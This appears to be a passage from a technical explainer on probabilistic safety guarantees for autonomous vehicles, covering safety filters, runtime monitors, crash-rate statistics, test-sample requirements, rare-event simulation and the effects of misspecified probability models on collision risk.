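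In the gap example, suppose the other driver's behaviour is uncertain only when the gap is 1 or less. On the new scale, V is 27 × (1/3)ˣ, which is 9 at a gap of 1, so the risk limit from a gap of 3 rises from 3.7% to 11%. But if the driver behaves differently at every distance, as in the drop from 0.75 to 0.6, the changed region includes gaps of 4 and more, where V is below 1, so the method recovers nothing. An unexpected driving style affects every state in which the two cars interact, unlike spilled water, which stays in one room.

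Engineers may not know that the dynamics have changed. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) test the one-step condition while the system is running. Their monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1, repeatedly bets that V will rise, and raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 1/δ. As long as the condition holds, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the wealth is a supermartingale. By the same argument as for V, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most δ, however long the monitor runs. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies a similar test to learned certificates that nobody has verified.

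For the two cars, one possible bet multiplies the wealth by 1.6 when the gap shrinks and by 0.8 when it grows. If the gap grows with probability 0.75, the expected wealth stays at 1. If the true probability is 0.6, the wealth typically grows by 5.6% per step and takes about 55 steps to reach 20, the alarm level for δ = 5%. No other fixed stake typically makes the wealth grow faster. A 20-step merge ends long before that alarm level is reached, so the monitor would usually need data from several merges to detect that the other drivers were not behaving as assumed.

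### Safety filters

A designer can avoid proving anything about the network by adding a *safety filter*, also called a shield. The filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would break a safety condition.

A filter can use V for this check. It computes the expected value of V after the proposed action and allows the action if that value is no higher than the current V. Otherwise, it substitutes an acceptable action, usually the one closest to the proposal. This works only if an acceptable action exists. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes *control certificates*, which prove that one always exists. An optimiser then chooses the action during operation.

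Suppose the network can press on, which makes the gap grow with probability 0.6, or hold back, which makes it grow with probability 0.75. The designer accepts a 5% risk from a gap of 3 and chooses V(x) = 0.368ˣ, since 0.368³ is just under 0.05. On average, pressing on multiplies V by 1.31 and holding back multiplies it by 0.96. The filter therefore blocks every proposal to press on and makes the car hold back. If the network had more options, the filter would accept any that gave the gap at least a 73.1% chance of growing.

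As long as the filter finds an acceptable action in every state where V is below 1, the network and filter together satisfy the certificate's conditions, and the risk in the model stays below 5% whatever the network proposes. The network's size and training don't matter, which is a big advantage over certifying the network itself. However, someone still has to find V, and a learned V needs verification like any other.

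A chance-constrained planner can also act as a filter. It takes the proposed action as the first step of a plan and looks for a continuation that meets the limit. If it finds none, the car follows the planner's own plan instead. But if each check allows the full ε again, the filter doesn't limit the risk of the whole manoeuvre. Replanning caused the same problem for the game planners. A filter that uses V avoids it because, even after V rises when the gap shrinks by chance, the filter still prevents any further expected increase. A planner could do something similar by carrying the remaining risk budget from one check to the next, as Lu and Yi's algorithm does with its cost budget.

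Sometimes no action is acceptable. In the example with a 1 m standard deviation, the planner needs a mean gap of 4.645 m. If a gust leaves the car where it can achieve a mean gap of at most 4 m, the lowest available risk is 16%, and the filter has to use a fallback such as hard braking. ε includes the chance of reaching such positions if the designer counted them as unsafe when constructing V, but not if the guarantee assumes a feasible plan at every step.

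Braking isn't always a safe fallback, because the car behind may be too close. A filter that assumes other drivers never make room can also bring back the frozen robot problem, even when the network has learned to negotiate a merge.

The filter still needs a model of the other drivers, because their next move affects the next gap. If holding back actually gives the gap only a 60% chance of growing, the filter approves an action that increases V by 31% on average, and the true risk from a gap of 3 is again 30%. With a filter, the proof no longer depends on the network, but it still depends on M. The designer can at least give the filter a more pessimistic M than the training simulator, though the filter will then intervene more often.

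### Checks around commercial driving models

Companies that use learned planners also separate the component that proposes a trajectory from the one that checks it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that produces the car's trajectories and a separate onboard validation layer that verifies them. Waymo (2026) called this design "non-negotiable" for expanding its driverless service and described the validation layer as "a separate, AI-based safety system" that monitors every proposed trajectory. It argued against relying purely on *end-to-end* networks, which turn camera pixels directly into steering commands, because it is hard to understand how they make decisions. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, says even the best AI models "still hallucinate".

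NVIDIA sells a safety system called Halos to carmakers and robotaxi companies. In the launch announcement, Marco Pavone, NVIDIA's lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, says that end-to-end development rules out traditional compositional design and verification, in which engineers build and check a system part by part. The product brief shows an end-to-end model alongside a conventional system with separate perception, prediction and planning. Safety guardrails pass on either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan from the conventional system. NVIDIA also pairs its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks, according to its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

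A fallback planner partly solves the problem of what to do when the checker rejects a proposal. The checker enforces a chance constraint only if its designers have specified the unsafe event, the horizon, ε and a probability law for the other road users. Without these, the checker may still prevent many crashes, but nobody can prove or test a probability that hasn't been stated.

A checker that is a trained network also needs its own evidence that it works. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous trajectory on one trip in 1,000, and the checker misses one dangerous trajectory in 1,000. If their errors are independent, a dangerous trajectory gets through on one trip in a million. If the checker misses half of the planner's dangerous proposals because both misjudge the same unusual drivers, one gets through on one trip in 2,000. Separate software doesn't guarantee independent errors, since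 both components have to predict the same people's behavior and may have learned from the same recordings.

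## How small the probability must be and how much testing that takes

One way to choose ε for a car on public roads is to start from how often human drivers crash. Crash statistics are rates per mile, but a chance constraint usually covers a manoeuvre of a few seconds, so the two must be converted to a common unit before they can be compared.

### From a manoeuvre to a mile

At 30 mph, a car takes 120 million seconds to drive a million miles. That is 12 million windows of ten seconds, the horizon in Ren and colleagues' intersection test. One crash per million miles is therefore a risk of about 8 in 100 million per window. At 15 mph, the car takes twice as many windows to cover the same distance, so the risk per window halves.

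The 5% limit in the game planners' tests is 600,000 times larger. Even a very unsafe car would meet a 5% limit applied to every window. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. At 30 mph, that is a risk of 0.025% per window, or 1/200 of the 5% limit.

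But the planners' limit doesn't apply to every window. It covers a conflict, such as a merge, and the unsafe event is often a clearance violation instead of a crash. The conversion then has three factors:

crashes per mile = conflicts per mile × violations per conflict × crashes per violation

Suppose a car meets one conflict per mile and violates the clearance limit in 5% of them. To crash only once in a million miles, at most one violation in 50,000 can end in a crash. In the running example, where the gap has a mean of 4.645 m and a standard deviation of 1 m, the Gaussian model gives a probability of 1.7 in a million that the gap reaches zero. That is 1.7 crashes per million miles, so a 5% limit on clearance violations isn't necessarily reckless. However, this figure depends on the far tail of the Gaussian, where small errors in M matter most.

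### Replanning and the risk of a trip

A ten-mile trip at 30 mph takes 20 minutes. At one crash per million miles, the risk of a crash on that trip is 0.001%, which is also the limit that the passengers chose in Ono and colleagues' aircraft example. A planner that replans every 0.2 seconds makes 6,000 plans during the trip. If each plan is allowed a 5% risk, the union bound on the risk for the whole trip is 300, which sets no limit because a probability cannot exceed 1.

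The true risk may be much lower than the constraint allows, because the car carries out only the first 0.2 seconds of each plan before replanning. Suppose a car follows another whose predicted position has a standard deviation that grows by 0.5 m per second. The planner looks 3 seconds ahead and must keep a gap of at least 3 m with 95% probability at each step. This requires a mean gap of 3.16 m after 0.2 seconds and 5.47 m after 3 seconds. If the car holds a steady mean gap of 5.47 m, only a prediction error of almost 25 standard deviations could bring the gap below 3 m before the next plan.

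Now suppose the car plans to drop back from 3.16 m to 5.47 m over the next 3 seconds, but it replans every 0.2 seconds and puts off dropping back each time, so it stays at 3.16 m. Every plan satisfies the constraint, yet the car runs a 5% risk at every step, which adds up to 15 expected violations a minute.

To bound the risk of the whole trip, the designer has to limit the risk of the part of each plan that the car carries out and subtract that risk from a running budget. A safety filter can keep the same kind of budget across its checks. If the trip's total allowed risk of 0.001% is split equally over 6,000 plans, each plan is allowed a risk of 1.7 in a billion, which in a Gaussian model requires a margin of almost six standard deviations.

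### How often cars crash

Waymo publishes crash rates for its driverless cars, which had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. It compares these with rates of police-reported crashes in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read reports of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and kept the 22% they judged a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Both comparisons leave out freeways and count crashes regardless of fault.

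| Source | Crash counted | Waymo cars, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Human drivers, per 100 million windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 31 |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 13 |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
| Teoh and colleagues | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 34 |
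| Teoh and colleagues | Any injury, if serious enough to report | 0.28 | 1.49 | 12 |

The last column assumes 30 mph and ten-second windows.

Teoh and colleagues estimate that Waymo's rate for all police-reportable crashes is 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For injury crashes, the ratio is 0.19, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.32. Waymo calculates its own intervals with an exact Poisson method. Its published reductions imply about 183 injury crashes, which gives an interval of 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. They imply only three crashes with a serious injury or death, which gives an interval of 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles, a 14-fold range.

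The definition of a crash matters at least as much as the sample size. Waymo's estimate of the human injury-crash rate is 2.5 times the one Teoh and colleagues use. Waymo adjusts its estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police, and it gives more weight to dense areas, where people crash more. Its count for its own cars is also higher because it includes any alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues usually left out a crash if someone complained of pain but walked away. The two ratios of Waymo's rate to the human rate still nearly agree, at 0.18 and 0.19. This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do, but a designer who wants ε to match human drivers needs the absolute rate, which depends on the definition.

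Some of these crashes are also hard for the car to prevent. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of its 64 police-reportable crashes. Its rate of running into the car ahead was 91% below the human rate, but its rate of being hit from behind was only 40% lower, and the interval for that figure includes zero difference. If the unsafe event is "any collision", ε must be large enough to allow for collisions caused by other people's mistakes.

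Deaths are rarer still, with the US road safety agency NHTSA (2026) estimating 1.10 per 100 million miles for 2025, or about one per billion windows. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance on the same kinds of streets, so a fleet only as safe as they are would have had a one in three chance of having none.

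### What regulators ask for

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They also need an audited safety management system, credible test environments and continuous monitoring after deployment (UN News, 2026), and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

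The drafts relied on these elements more than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The law firm Sidley also noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the draft technical regulation avoided "a single, bright-line performance metric". A designer can't simply copy ε from such a rule.

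It is also hard to turn "competent human" into a number, because the human rates in the table include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo also compares its software in simulation with a model driver who is unimpaired and watching the conflict, but it can't give a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. The standard is therefore presumably stricter than the average human rate, by an unknown factor.

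*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how fully automated vehicles obtain approval in the EU. Guidance on the regulation from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has an appendix on safety targets and acceptance criteria.

In the US, a federal order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't work out how often other companies' cars crash (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). A regulator would need each company's mileage to check a limit on crashes per mile.

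### Testing with no failures

A test without failures follows the same arithmetic as the 90 sampled gap errors: a policy with a true risk of ε or more completes n independent runs without a violation with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which must be no more than δ. For δ = 5%, or 95% confidence, the numbers are:

| Risk limit ε | Runs needed, all without a violation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
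| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million |

For small ε, showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below ε takes close to 3/ε trials without a failure. Ren and colleagues' 50 robot runs without a collision rule out only risks above 5.8%. A fleet has to drive 3 million miles without a crash to show a rate below one crash per million miles, and about 272 million miles without a death to show a rate below 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars have driven almost exactly that far, but Waymo says the distance is too short for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

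The test is also hard to pass. A policy with a true risk of 2.5%, half the 5% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 59 runs without a violation. At a true risk of 0.5%, the chance is 74%. The tester can allow one violation by planning for 93 runs, or two by planning for 124, but must choose before testing starts. Adding runs after a failure until the result looks good enough makes δ larger than stated.

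The runs in the table must be independent and come from the conditions in which the car will drive. Ten-second windows from one trip share the same weather, road and traffic, so 30 million windows from a sunny month are much weaker evidence than 30 million such runs. A proof would make the runs unnecessary, but it needs equations for everything on the road.

### Rare-event simulation

Simulated miles are cheaper than real ones, but ordinary simulation needs just as many because nearly all runs are uneventful. Rare-event methods concentrate computing time on runs that are becoming dangerous, then correct the probability estimate for this oversampling.

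*Importance sampling* changes the probabilities of events in the simulator. The tester might make hard braking by the car ahead ten times as common, then count each resulting crash as a tenth of a crash. When the tester changes the probabilities of many random quantities at once, these correction factors multiply and become unreliable.

Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024), in *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, use *splitting* instead. In their example, two self-driving cars in the outer lanes of a three-lane road move towards the same free space in the middle lane. Only one of the cars can notice the other and turn back. Each car has six nested ellipses around it, the largest twice the size of the smallest. The cars reach level 1 when their largest ellipses touch, and they have collided when the smallest ones do. The method goes through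 the levels in order:

1. Simulate 100 runs from the start and record the share that reach level 1.
2. Copy the runs that got there, from the moment they reached the level, until there are 100 again.
3. Continue every copy with fresh random disturbances and record the share that reach the next level.
4. Repeat until level 6 and multiply the six shares.

If a tenth of the runs reached the next level each time, only 600 partial runs would give an estimated probability of one in a million.

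At the safest setting, Zaker and colleagues estimated a collision risk of 5.4 in 10 million, while ordinary simulation produced no collisions. Their estimate is an average over 100 repetitions, which together took at most 60,000 partial runs. At that risk, ordinary simulation would produce an average of one collision per 1.8 million full runs. At the two riskiest settings, where both methods recorded collisions, the two methods' estimates differed by less than 10%.

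The two methods agree less well at the third setting, where splitting gave 7.6 collisions in a million runs and ordinary simulation produced none. The ordinary estimates at the other two settings are exact multiples of one in a million, which suggests about a million runs each. With that many runs at the third setting, ordinary simulation should have produced seven or eight collisions if the splitting estimate was right, and would produce none by chance only about once in 2,000 tries. Either the number of runs was smaller there or the splitting estimate was too high. Confidence intervals would help to settle this, but the paper reports averages without them.

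Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the probability distribution used in the simulator. The five settings differ in the size of the area within which the first car notices the other. Enlarging that area by 10% in each direction cut the estimated risk 350-fold, from 1.9 in 10,000 to 5.4 in 10 million. An engineer who misjudged its dimensions by 10% could therefore report a risk to two significant figures and be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

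The cars in this test steer by a simple formula, but splitting only needs to run the policy, so it would also work for a neural network. It does require warning signs before a crash, as when a car drifts towards another and passes through the levels one by one. If a network fails to recognise a pedestrian in one frame out of a billion, the earlier levels don't distinguish the runs in which this is about to happen, so splitting helps little.

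Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method tests many dangerous situations with little computing time. But it includes only situations in which people failed, so it can miss those in which only the software would fail.

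### After retraining

Thirty million runs without a failure are evidence only about the network tested, so the count restarts at zero after retraining.

Some evidence can carry over if the two networks usually act alike. Given the same disturbances, their runs are identical until the new network first chooses a different action. Therefore

risk of new policy ≤ risk of old policy + probability that the new policy ever acts differently

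The bound keeps the risk per window near one in 10 million only if the new network acts differently from the old one in at most about one window in 10 million. Retraining usually changes almost every action slightly, which makes the bound useless. The bound could help with an update that takes effect only in very rare situations.

Waymo's published rates combine all its software releases, because splitting the miles among them would leave too few for each. A bad release can go unnoticed in the total. If one version drove 5 million miles with twice the usual rate of injury crashes, it would add only three or four crashes to the 183. Waymo therefore evaluates each new version separately before release and uses the crash record to check whether that approval process works. This makes the record evidence about the process that produces the policies, and it is evidence that the next policy is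 safe only if the process keeps working as well as before.

Regulators have to decide how much to rely on such a process. A paper the Netherlands submitted to a UN group on AI in October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, describes a system that covers a vehicle's whole life and avoids "re-approval of model updates".

Frequent retraining also makes it more likely that some version passes its test by luck. A policy with a true risk of exactly 5% has a 4.8% chance of completing 59 runs without a violation. If a team trains 20 such versions and tests each one, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Dividing δ by 20 restores the original confidence and raises the test to 117 runs per version, which adds little work in simulation. For a risk limit of one in 10 million, the same correction raises the requirement from 30 million runs per version to 60 million.

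## What happens when the probability model is wrong

Proofs, safety filters and simulated tests all give the probability of a collision under M, the assumed probability model for disturbances and other drivers. *Misspecification* is any difference between M and the actual distribution on the road. When M is misspecified, a car's collision risk can be far higher than its designers computed, even if their calculations were correct.

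### A bound that covers any error

Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, define the *total variation distance* between two probability laws as the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. A collision is one such event, so for a given policy

true risk ≤ risk under M + total variation distance

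The distance in this inequality is between the true and modelled probability distributions over whole trajectories. The inequality does not depend on how the policy works, so it holds for a neural network as well as for a linear rule.

Designers usually know more about the error in a single step. Suppose that in every state the model's distribution for the next state is within η of the true one. Then, by a lemma in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), the modelled and true distributions of the state after H steps are at most Hη apart. If the state includes a "safe so far" bit, the last state shows whether any violation occurred, so the same bound covers the joint constraint. An error of 0.001 per step can add up to 0.05 over 50 steps, so when the certified risk is 0.1%, the true risk may be as high as 5.1%.

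Real errors can come close to this worst case. If the other driver has a 0.001 chance per step of swerving into the car and M leaves out swerves, the true risk over 50 steps is just under 5%. In the two-car merge, where the other driver followed the opposite equilibrium 5% of the time, the bound was 10% and the true risk was 9.7%.

An error of 0.001 is also very small. For a Gaussian prediction with a standard deviation of 1 m, it is enough for the mean to be off by 2.5 mm or the standard deviation by 0.2%.

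Goodall and Belardinelli apply this reasoning to a safety filter with a learned model. A network learns from experience to simulate what happens next. Before each action, the filter simulates many possible futures and hands control to a backup policy if too many of them are unsafe. It uses a tighter limit to allow for error in the estimate. If the estimate is accurate to within one percentage point, a filter that intervenes above 4% keeps the risk below 5%. But for that accuracy over 50 steps, the theorem would require the mean of a Gaussian prediction with a spread of 1 m to be right to within 0.2 mm in every state, even if the spread were perfect. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption "quite strong". A model can evidently prevent many violations without meeting it. In one simulated navigation task, versions of the filter had 9,400 to 13,900 violations over a million training frames,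 compared with 25,000 for a penalty method without a filter.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) give a similar condition in *RECREG* for problems with finitely many states. To estimate the risk to within a chosen error, the filter needs a model whose error per step is at most the chosen error divided by the number of steps.

The bound does not depend on the direction of an error. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) shows, for limits on expected cost, that a gap between simulation and reality reduces safety slack only when the simulator is optimistic. The bound also does not depend on whether the error concerns likely or unlikely outcomes. If M has a standard deviation of 1 m and the true standard deviation is 1.5 m, the total variation distance is 0.19. The bound then adds 19 percentage points to the planned risk, whether that risk is 5% or one in ten million.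 The actual increase in risk depends on the tail of the distribution.

### Why small limits are fragile

If a Gaussian model underestimates the standard deviation, the risk grows by a larger factor when the planned risk is smaller. For a planned risk of 5%, the safety margin is 1.645 standard deviations. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 times the assumed one, that margin is only 1.10 true standard deviations, and the risk is 14%. For a planned risk of one in ten million, the same error shrinks the margin from 5.20 standard deviations to 3.47 and raises the risk to about 2.6 in ten thousand, which is 2,600 times the planned risk. The factor is larger because the Gaussian tail probability falls roughly as exp(−z²/2), where z is the margin in standard deviations. Dividing z by 1.5 divides the exponent by 2.25, which raises the probability by a larger factor when z is large.

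| Planned risk | True risk if the standard deviation is 10% larger | True risk if it is 50% larger | True risk with the correct standard deviation but heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7% | 14% | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 2.0% | 0.29% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.1 in a million | 2.6 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 |

A distribution has *heavy tails* if large errors are more common than in a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. In the last column, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 0.87 m in 99% of cases and 5 m in the other 1%, perhaps because those drivers are distracted. The overall standard deviation is still the 1 m that the planner assumes. With the 5% limit, the violation rate stays well below the limit. With the smallest limit, the rate is 15,000 times too high, and almost all of those violations come from the 1% of cases with the larger standard deviation.

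A designer can more easily use data to show that a probability model is wrong than to show that it is right. One error beyond 5.2 standard deviations in a thousand records would be enough to reject a Gaussian model. If the records contained no such error, the designer could conclude only that errors that large have a probability below about 0.3%.

Assuming the wrong shape for the error distribution can also make a planner too cautious. Park and Manocha (2019), in *Efficient Probabilistic Collision Detection for Non-Gaussian Noise Distributions*, model depth camera errors as bounded. A Gaussian fitted to these errors gives some probability to errors beyond the bound, so it overstates the collision probability. Using a mixture of Gaussians with the tails cut off removed 90% of the overestimate.

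A wrong probability model can also make the planner choose the wrong route. Gupta, Singh and Krishna (2022), in *Leveraging Distributional Bias For Reactive Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty*, simulated a robot with lopsided position errors, so one side of an obstacle was safer to pass than the other. A Gaussian fitted to these errors is symmetric, so both sides looked equally good and the robot chose between them at random. The planner succeeded in 95.5% of runs when it used samples of the true noise and in 72% when it used the Gaussian fit. A different planner that also assumed Gaussian noise succeeded in 89%, so how much the Gaussian fit lowers the success rate depends on how the planner uses it.

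### Human drivers on German motorways

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, tested whether learned models of human driving are accurate at the low violation probabilities required on public roads. They put the necessary limit at one in 100 million per ten seconds. The smallest limit they found in the planning literature was 0.1%, which would allow a violation about every three hours.

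Cheng and colleagues used highD, a set of vehicle trajectories that drones recorded above German motorways. They cut the trajectories into ten-second pieces. For each test piece, they looked for training pieces with similar surrounding traffic in which the car had followed the same path, to within 2 feet, for the first two seconds. They fitted a probability distribution to what the cars did next. Then they counted how often the test cars left the region that should have contained them with probability 1 − ε.

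A perfect model would produce as many violations as expected at every ε. The test favoured the models. Every test situation had close matches in the training data, and the models were given each car's target lane. Violations counted only if they happened within two seconds, since a real planner would have replanned by then.

| Model | Result at larger limits | Result at smaller limits |
|---|---|---|
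| Single Gaussian | Roughly valid at 1% and above | Highly inaccurate below 1% |
| Mixture of two to four Gaussians | Usable down to about 1% | No better than the single Gaussian |
| Smallest convex tube around a share 1 − ε of the trajectories | Much better than the Gaussian above 10% | Accuracy falls rapidly as ε shrinks |
| Scenario optimisation | Cautious: about 5% of cars left regions with a 14% limit | 40,000 trajectories reach only about 0.01% |

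The models often mispredicted the probability of rare events by several orders of magnitude. Cheng and colleagues point to drivers who nearly always stay in their lane but occasionally swerve out of it. They also fitted a Gaussian to 10,000 artificial data points and tested it on ten million. When the data were Gaussian, the fit was accurate even at low limits on the probability of a violation. When the data also contained non-uniform noise, violations were about ten times as common as expected, and adding training points didn't help.

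The regions also become too large to plan around. The five-standard-deviation region, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 10 million, extended into the neighbouring lanes, and a region for one in 100 million would be even larger. A planner that avoided such a region would have difficulty driving alongside another car.

The convex tube makes no assumption about shape, but it needs data in proportion to 1/ε. Cheng and colleagues extended this trend to one in 100 million and arrived at trillions of kilometres of driving. All the cars and trucks in the US together drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. A better algorithm is unlikely to help much, because a lower bound from learning theory grows at least as fast:

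examples needed ≥ constant × (ln(1/ε) + d) / ε

where d measures how flexible the model is.

The trillions are a rough guide, since they come from extending a straight line far beyond the data. Observing an event of probability one in 100 million takes about 30 million kilometres of driving at motorway speed. Waymo's driverless cars have already covered more than ten times that distance, with other road users around them for much of it. A large fleet can therefore record some very rare behaviour, but a planner's constraint requires the probability of that behaviour in the car's particular situation.

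A driver can also swerve out of the predicted region without hitting anything, so the true collision risk may be well below ε. But a planner that uses these regions can't guarantee that lower risk without a further model of what happens after the swerve.

Cheng and colleagues suggest replacing some probabilities with rules that every driver must follow. For example, a driver may not pretend to yield to a merging vehicle and then speed up to hit it. Such a rule shrinks the region the planner has to avoid, but the guarantee doesn't cover a driver who breaks the rule.

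### What newer predictors have changed

Cheng and colleagues argue that neural networks can't do better, because most of them output a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians, and their tests already used the best fit of that kind. This argument is too strong, since a network that uses more information about the scene might separate the drivers who are about to swerve from the rest, and the errors within each group could be closer to Gaussian. But to be accurate at probabilities of one in 100 million, the network would have to recognise nearly every driver who is about to swerve.

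Networks that generate sample trajectories don't assume a Gaussian distribution. But at 0.05 seconds per sample, drawing 100 million samples would take almost two months. Faster hardware reduces this time, but the network may still generate behaviour that is rare in its training data at the wrong rate.

Much recent work is about *calibration*. A predictor is calibrated if its 95% regions contain the true position 95% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) warns that a predicted 90% region may not contain 90% of real outcomes, and that overconfident models can lead to collisions on plans that looked safe. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) recommends reporting how often regions contain the true position, alongside the usual accuracy measures.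 *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) says that deep-learning predictors still lack statistical guarantees on their errors.

In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) blame inaccurate spreads on the usual training objective, which rewards a network for giving high probability density to the position a person reached. A network can score well by improving its mean while its spread stays far too small or too large. They add a penalty for the difference between the percentage of positions that should fall within a given distance of the mean and the percentage that do. In a two-dimensional Gaussian, for example, 95% should fall within 2.45 standard deviations. On recordings of pedestrians, the new objective made the regions predicted by several existing networks significantly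 more reliable, and a planner that used those regions performed better.

This improves calibration for the bulk of the distribution, but probably not for the far tail, because the new objective averages the mismatch over the whole distribution. If a region should miss one position in ten million but really misses one in ten thousand, the mismatch there is only about 0.0001, so correcting it barely improves the objective.

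*Conformal prediction* also needs more data as the allowed probability of failure shrinks. It enlarges a region until it contains a chosen share of held-out examples, however the errors are distributed. A 5% limit requires at least 19 examples, and a limit of one in 100 million requires about 100 million.

### Predicted risk against observed collisions

Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, tested whether a planner's risk estimates were calibrated while it steered a simulated robot. The planner uses model predictive path integral (MPPI) control. It makes random changes to its current plan, simulates each variant and averages them, giving far more weight to those that best meet its objective. It then carries out the first action of the averaged plan and repeats the process.

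Their version tries 400 plans, each covering the next 2 seconds, and repeats this 20 times a second. It estimates each plan's collision probability from the uncertainty in the robot's position and in the pedestrians' future positions. It adds this probability to the plan's cost and rejects plans that exceed a limit.

Serfling and colleagues tested a robot that had to travel 36 m along a corridor among pedestrians. They made the reported uncertainty too small or too large, separately for the robot's position and for the pedestrians, and ran each combination at least 100 times. At every step they compared the predicted risk for the next step with the outcome, and counted a collision if a pedestrian was less than 0.8 m away.

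Two scores measure the accuracy of the planner's predicted collision probabilities, and lower is better for both. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. *Log loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the planner gave to the actual outcome. Log loss gives a heavier penalty when a collision follows a prediction of very low risk. A collision after a prediction of 0.1% adds a penalty of 6.9, compared with 3.0 after a prediction of 5%, while the Brier penalties are almost the same, at 1.0 and 0.9.

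The table gives the results for the densest crowd.

| Pedestrian uncertainty | Robot uncertainty | Predicted risk per step | Steps with a collision | Brier score | Log loss | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 0.09% | 4.82% | 0.047 | 1.04 | 88% |
| Too small | Too large | 0.04% | 5.31% | 0.053 | 1.16 | 47% |
| Too large | Too small | 1.59% | 4.06% | 0.035 | 0.13 | 95% |
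| Too large | Too large | 0.76% | 4.83% | 0.045 | 0.20 | 67% |

When both uncertainties were too small, collisions were over 50 times as common as predicted. Always predicting a 4.8% chance of collision, regardless of the scene, would have given a log loss of about 0.19 and a slightly better Brier score than the planner's.

Overestimating pedestrian uncertainty while underestimating robot uncertainty gave the best scores and the most completed runs. It also slowed the robot from 0.80 to 0.72 m/s, a mild form of the frozen robot problem. The planner still underestimated its risk, as it did in all 12 combinations of crowd density and miscalibration.

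Exaggerating both uncertainties halved the predicted risk. The robot sped up again to 0.80 m/s, and the share of completed runs fell from 95% to 67%. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to *probability dilution*, in which greater uncertainty lowers the computed risk.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. To exaggerate the robot's uncertainty, the researchers changed the settings of its localisation software, which may also have made its position estimates worse. The paper also defines the risk limit inconsistently. One equation caps the risk at 5%, while another rejects a plan only if its risk exceeds 95%. If the software followed the second equation, the limit would hardly ever have taken effect, and the results would mostly reflect the risk term in the cost function.

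### Probability dilution

Suppose a planner predicts that its car will pass another at a distance of 10 m, and a collision means that their centres come within 2 m of each other. The prediction error is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation in every horizontal direction. The computed collision risk is 0.0013% if the standard deviation is 2 m and about 1.5% if it is 7 m, but only 0.08% if it is 50 m.

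Up to a standard deviation of about 7 m, a wider spread puts more probability inside the collision circle. Beyond that, the probability is spread over so large an area that less of it falls inside the circle. The computed risk never exceeds 1.5% in this example, so a planner with a 5% limit would accept the pass however poor its data. With a standard deviation of 50 m, the computed risk would be 0.08% even if the planner predicted a direct hit.

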